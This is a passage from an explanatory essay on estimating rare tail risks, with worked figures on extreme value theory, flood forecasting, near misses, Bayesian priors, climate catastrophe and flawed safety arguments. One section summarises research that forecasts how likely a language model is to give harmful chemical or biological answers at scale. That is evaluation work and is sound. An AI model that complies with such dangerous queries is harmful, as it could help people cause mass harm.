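Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, like that of a Pareto law with a = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential law. If ξ is negative, no loss can exceed u + σ/|ξ|. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares the theorem to the central limit theorem and notes that most well-known distributions satisfy its conditions.

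An analyst can therefore estimate two numbers from the k losses above the threshold and use them to describe the whole tail, including the part beyond the largest loss in the sample. The loss that a fraction q of cases exceed is about:

u + (σ/ξ) × ((k/(nq))^ξ − 1)

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims, of which 50 exceed u = $1 million, and the fitted scale σ is also $1 million. The insurer wants to know about one-in-100,000 claims, which are 100 times rarer than the rarest it can expect to find in its sample.

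| Shape ξ | Claim size that 1 in 1,000 exceed | Claim size that 1 in 100,000 exceed | Average of the worst 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | $3.7 million | $5.1 million | $5.2 million |
| 0 | $4.9 million | $9.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 0.2 | $6.9 million | $23.5 million | $30 million |
| 0.5 | $13 million | $140 million | $282 million |

With 50 claims above the threshold and a true shape of 0.2, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.17, so the data can't rule out a shape of 0 or 0.5. The values in the last column for those two shapes differ by a factor of 27, although a fit with a higher ξ usually has a lower σ, which narrows the range somewhat. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 11,500 claims in total, far fewer than the 10 million needed to observe 100 of the one-in-100,000 claims directly.

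The saving depends on the law holding at the chosen threshold. A higher threshold improves the approximation but leaves fewer losses to fit. Lam and Mottet (2015), in *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, point out that no general result shows how high the threshold has to be. The dispute over epidemic deaths was partly about this. Cirillo and Taleb estimated the tail parameter ξ at 1.62, while Corral's log-normal distribution has a ξ that approaches 0 far enough out in the tail.

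Extrapolation also can't reveal a kind of event that differs from those in the sample. If one claim in 50,000 came from a type of accident that costs $1 billion, most samples of 1,000 claims would miss it, and the fitted curve would be the same as if such accidents never happened. Engelke and colleagues write that there is no information where there are no data, and that any guarantee there requires further assumptions.

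### Forecasting floods

A conformal prediction interval is a range that contains the next outcome with probability at least 1−α. If we count an outcome outside the interval as a loss of 1, the smallest-sample calculation for conformal risk control applies here. With n calibration cases, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n+1) with a finite interval, so a stricter target makes the interval infinitely wide.

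In *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) use the generalised Pareto law to get a finite interval. They start with a model that predicts a high quantile of the outcome and record how far each calibration outcome lies above or below the prediction. They then fit the law to the largest 5% of these differences and extrapolate. Because the fitted curve may be wrong, they add an upper confidence limit on the extrapolated quantile. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, they allot about half to outcomes beyond the true quantile and half to the chance that the confidence limit is too low.

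They tested this on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and target miss rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, repeating each experiment 100 times. Extrapolating without the confidence limit often gave too many misses when the sample was small. With their preferred type of confidence limit and a perfect starting model, the average miss rate met the target in every scenario. With a realistic neural network, it slightly exceeded the target in one scenario, which combined the strictest target with the largest sample. The method's intervals were often wider than necessary, especially when the data had light tails. With 1,000 cases and the strictest target, the calculation failed numerically in 85% of the repetitions, and the researchers suggest a fallback method for such cases.

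They also forecast the next day's flow of the river Aare in Bern, which has caused several major floods. They calibrated on ten years of daily data and tested on the following 38 years. At a target miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the standard method gave infinite intervals, while theirs gave finite ones and met the target with every forecasting model they tried.

The test provides little evidence about whether the method meets that target, though. Only 1.4 misses were expected in 38 years, so a method with twice the permitted miss rate would still have about a 23% chance of passing. Pasche and colleagues also left out the years after 1999 because the distribution had shifted substantially. That was reasonable for testing the statistics, but a city relying on the forecasts would still have needed them in those years. They acknowledge that their method has no finite-sample guarantee and that none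 is possible this far beyond the data without further assumptions.

### Forecasting harmful answers

Extrapolation needs losses that vary in size. If a system either fails or doesn't, a record without failures contains no moderately large losses to extrapolate from. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, solve this by measuring each query's probability of producing a harmful answer. A model might refuse a request every time in a test and still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of complying.

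The method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the highest scores follow an exponential tail, which is equivalent to setting ξ to 0. It fits a straight line through the ten highest scores and extends it to more queries. The exponent of the highest probability, written as a power of ten, then shrinks toward zero by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6, so the forecast is 10^(−4.5) for 10,000 queries and about 10^(−3.4), or 1 in 2,400, for 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10^(−5.5) instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1 in 400.

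The main experiment used 100,000 queries, written by a language model, for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Some were very far off, so the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the scores. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is, and this happened 34% of the time with the new method and 72% of the time with the log-normal.

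These tests mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword.

Jones and colleagues suggest extending the line to billions of queries, but they tested it at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. In those tests, the sampled and future queries also came from the same source, whereas real users adapt. Angell and colleagues note that the method requires the distribution of queries in use and an estimate of each query's probability of harm.

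### Choosing the option with the lightest tail

Someone choosing between options may only need to rank them by tail risk, not estimate the size of each risk. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, compare options by their tail index, which is ξ for a heavy-tailed loss. They estimate it by averaging ln(loss/threshold) over the losses above a threshold. An option with a smaller index than all the others also has the lowest VaR and CVaR once the tail fraction is small enough.

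The option with the lower tail index may be safer only for extremely rare events. Suppose the loss exceeded in a fraction q of cases is 10q^(−0.2) for option A and q^(−0.3) for option B. Option A has the lower index (0.2 versus 0.3), but its one-in-1,000 loss is about 40, while option B's is about 8. Option A becomes safer only for events rarer than 1 in 10 billion.

Ahn and Kim address this in an improved version that uses the index to extrapolate from each option's 90% VaR, so the size of ordinary large losses also counts. They simulated ten options with the same average loss, using three types of heavy-tailed distribution and 10,000 repetitions. Both versions chose the wrong option less often than methods that estimated the tail risk directly. They then made the tenth option a copy of the best one with every loss 10% larger. Because the copy had the same index as the best option, the original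 version was wrong at least about half the time even with large samples, while the improved version still made fewer errors than the other methods.

Neither version works for light-tailed losses, so the user has to know beforehand that the tails are heavy.

### Assuming only a convex tail

The generalised Pareto law is a strong assumption when few losses exceed the threshold. Lam and Mottet assume only that the probability density is convex beyond the threshold, meaning it falls more and more gently. All the common distributions behave this way far enough out. From the data, they estimate the density's height and slope at the threshold and the share of outcomes beyond it. They then search all the convex tails that fit these estimates for the one with the highest risk.

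In one test, they drew samples of 200 from a log-normal distribution and calculated 95% upper bounds on the probability of landing in various intervals far out in the tail. They repeated this 100 times:

| Interval | True probability | Generalised Pareto bounds that held | Convex-tail bounds that held | Average convex-tail bound divided by the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.0021 | 62% | 94% | 4.8 |
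| 6 to 7 | 0.00012 | 51% | 100% | 36 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.0000035 | 37% | 100% | 660 |

The generalised Pareto bounds did much worse here than in the flood paper's simulations. They came from only about 24 losses above the threshold, and Lam and Mottet used a symmetric confidence interval, which Pasche and colleagues consider unrealistic for large quantiles. So part of the failure comes from how the interval was built. But someone with 200 observations and no knowledge of the true distribution couldn't have told that the bounds were failing.

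The convex-tail bounds were reliable but became very loose further into the tail. Lam and Mottet found a similar gap with 2,156 Danish fire insurance losses, of which only seven exceeded 50 million kroner. For a contract covering the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million, the upper bound on the average payout was 1.99 million kroner with a convex tail and 0.23 million with the generalised Pareto law. They recommend the Pareto fit for estimating the order of magnitude and the convex-tail bound for a reliable limit.

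The method covers only bounded quantities, so it needs the contract's cap. Without a cap, the average loss can't be bounded even if the tail is convex, because a convex tail can still put a tiny probability on enormous losses.

### Near misses

Suppose events that could become disasters occur with probability r, and a fraction f of them do. The probability of a disaster is then p = r × f. The events that don't become disasters are near misses. They are common enough to count, so counting them seems likely to shorten the test.

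Counting near misses does not by itself tighten the bound on p, the probability of disaster per trial. Suppose 1,000 trials include 50 dangerous situations and no disasters. By the rule of three, f, the fraction of dangerous situations that end in disaster, is at most about 3/50, or 6%. Multiplying by the rate of dangerous situations, r = 5%, bounds p at 0.3%, the same bound we would get from 1,000 trials without disasters if we ignored the near misses. The near misses help only if we can learn f in some other way.

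One way to estimate how often rare accidents happen is to measure how close near misses came to being accidents. Songchitruksa and Tarko proposed this for road junctions in 2006. They recorded the time between one car leaving a crossing point and another reaching it, then used extreme value theory to extrapolate to a gap of zero, which is a collision. This assumes that drivers behave similarly as the gap closes. The method would overestimate collisions if drivers swerve at the last second, and underestimate them if drivers never see the other car.

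Testers can also estimate the tail by starting tests from near misses. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail in turn, each with probability 1 in 100. Estimating the probability of disaster with a 10% error takes about 100 million trials of the whole system. Testing each safeguard separately, starting from the situation it would face, takes about 30,000 trials per safeguard for the same error. The starting situations have to be realistic, because whatever defeated the first two safeguards may also make the third more likely to fail.

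Analysts can also take f from a similar system. If Waymo reduced fatal crashes by the same 82% as injury crashes, its death rate would be about 0.2 per 100 million miles. But the crashes its software fails to avoid may differ in kind from those people fail to avoid, and the injury count can't show whether they are deadlier.

All these methods assume that near misses and disasters share causes, but sometimes they don't. A refinery's rate of slips and falls, for example, is little help in predicting whether a distillation tower is about to overflow. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

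People can also read a near miss as reassurance. On several space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, hot gas partly eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three because the seals had eroded only a third of the way through. Richard Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion was a sign that something was wrong, not a measure of the remaining margin.

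### What a prior adds to a clean record

Knowing how a system works can help more than extra data. Engelke and colleagues cite findings that physical weather models predict record-breaking events better than models that learn only from past weather. Patterns learned from milder storms may fail in a record storm, where the laws of physics still apply.

Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such knowledge with data. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing, and updates it with the test results. Few people can state a whole prior with confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed for software in 2011, requires an assessor to state only one or two features of the prior, then uses the least favourable prior that has those features.

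Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, from the design and inspection of a system, that its failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000. The aim is to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is most likely to survive the test. After n clean trials, the odds that the system meets the limit are:

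(0.9/0.1) × ((1 − 0.0001)/(1 − 0.001))ⁿ

Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, which takes about 830 clean trials:

| Prior confidence that p ≤ 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that p ≤ 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Without a prior, the rule of three requires about 3,000 tests with no failures. A weak prior can appear to require more testing than no prior because the two methods use somewhat different kinds of confidence. The Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this particular system, while the rule of three limits how often a procedure certifies bad systems.

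The 90% prior shortens the test by about 2,200 trials, but justifying that prior by testing alone would have taken about 23,000 trials without a failure. The engineering evidence for it therefore has to be very good. If the assessor was overconfident, the shorter test will pass bad systems more often. Even with an equally favourable prior, the flight-software target would require about 830 million hours without a failure.

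When an event is far too rare for a test to detect, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the prior. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system never fails, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in a million requests. After 1,000 requests without a failure, the assessor's confidence rises from 90% to 90.01%.

A vague prior doesn't solve this. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 1,000 trials without a failure is about 1 in 1,000. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives about 1 in 2,000. A prior that leans more strongly towards tiny rates can give 1 in 100,000 from the same record. If each failure loses $100 million, the expected cost per trial would be about $100,000, $50,000 or $1,000, depending on the prior.

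### Weitzman's argument on climate catastrophe

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that uncertainty of this kind could dominate the economics of climate change. Suppose future warming, or its effect on the economy, follows a bell curve whose spread we don't know exactly. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a heavier tail. If we know the spread, the probability of an outcome 10 standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻²³. If we have estimated the spread from only ten observations, the probability of an outcome 10 estimated standard deviations above the mean is nearly 1 in a million. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

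Weitzman then combined this tail with the standard assumption that an extra dollar adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. In the usual formula, the dollar's value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. With the heavier tail, the probability of extreme poverty falls more slowly than the value of a dollar rises. The expected value of one extra unit of guaranteed future consumption is then infinite, so society should apparently be willing to give up an unlimited amount now to provide it. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

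William Nordhaus replied that the infinity comes from the welfare formula. If the value of a dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, society should pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of losing everything. That would apply to asteroids and many other unlikely dangers as well as climate change, and people don't behave that way. If there is a limit on how bad the outcome can be, the expected value is finite.

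Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the answer still depends heavily on the limit set on how far consumption can fall. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 at today's consumption, its value quadruples each time consumption halves, and there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of falling to the lowest possible level. This catastrophe adds 0.01 to the expected value of a future dollar if the lowest level is 1% of today's consumption, and 100 if it is 0.01%. Weitzman accepted that some limit was needed, but his more durable point is that we can learn very little from ordinary data about where to put it.

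### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some risk estimates rely on neither testing nor extrapolation but on a theoretical argument. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, for example, physicists argued that its collisions couldn't create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the probability in such an argument is conditional on the argument being sound. The full calculation is:

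risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the argument gives a risk of 10⁻⁹ but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 10⁻⁶, so the total risk is about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation to lower its result to 10⁻¹² would barely change the total.

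Analysts can estimate the chance that a safety argument is flawed from the record of similar arguments. Cokol and colleagues reported in 2007 that journals had retracted 596 of about 9.4 million biomedical papers, or 1 in 16,000. They estimated that 10,000 to 100,000 would have been retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the most prominent ones, or about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. But many flaws leave a paper's conclusion intact, and a safety argument that hundreds of physicists have checked is probably more reliable than an average paper. Still, experts sometimes miss a decisive fact. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the bomb's designers treated one form of lithium as inert. It reacted, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

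An estimate of the risk if the safety argument is flawed is harder to justify. We have to go back to what we would have believed without the argument, because a flaw in it isn't evidence of danger. If we would already have put the risk at 10⁻⁹, the total stays near 10⁻⁹. A figure of 1 in 1,000 needs its own support, such as a plausible way for the disaster to happen. A history of similar experiments without a disaster could help put an upper limit on the risk, but if the disaster would have killed everyone, any surviving observer would see such a history however high the risk was.

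Adding a second argument with different premises can reduce the total risk much more than refining the first. One such argument is that cosmic rays with energies above the collider's have been striking the Earth and denser stars for billions of years, and those bodies are still there. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, both fail with probability 1 in 1,000,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. If a tenth of the flaws in one argument also undermine the other, because both rely on the same physics, the total risk is about 10⁻⁷.
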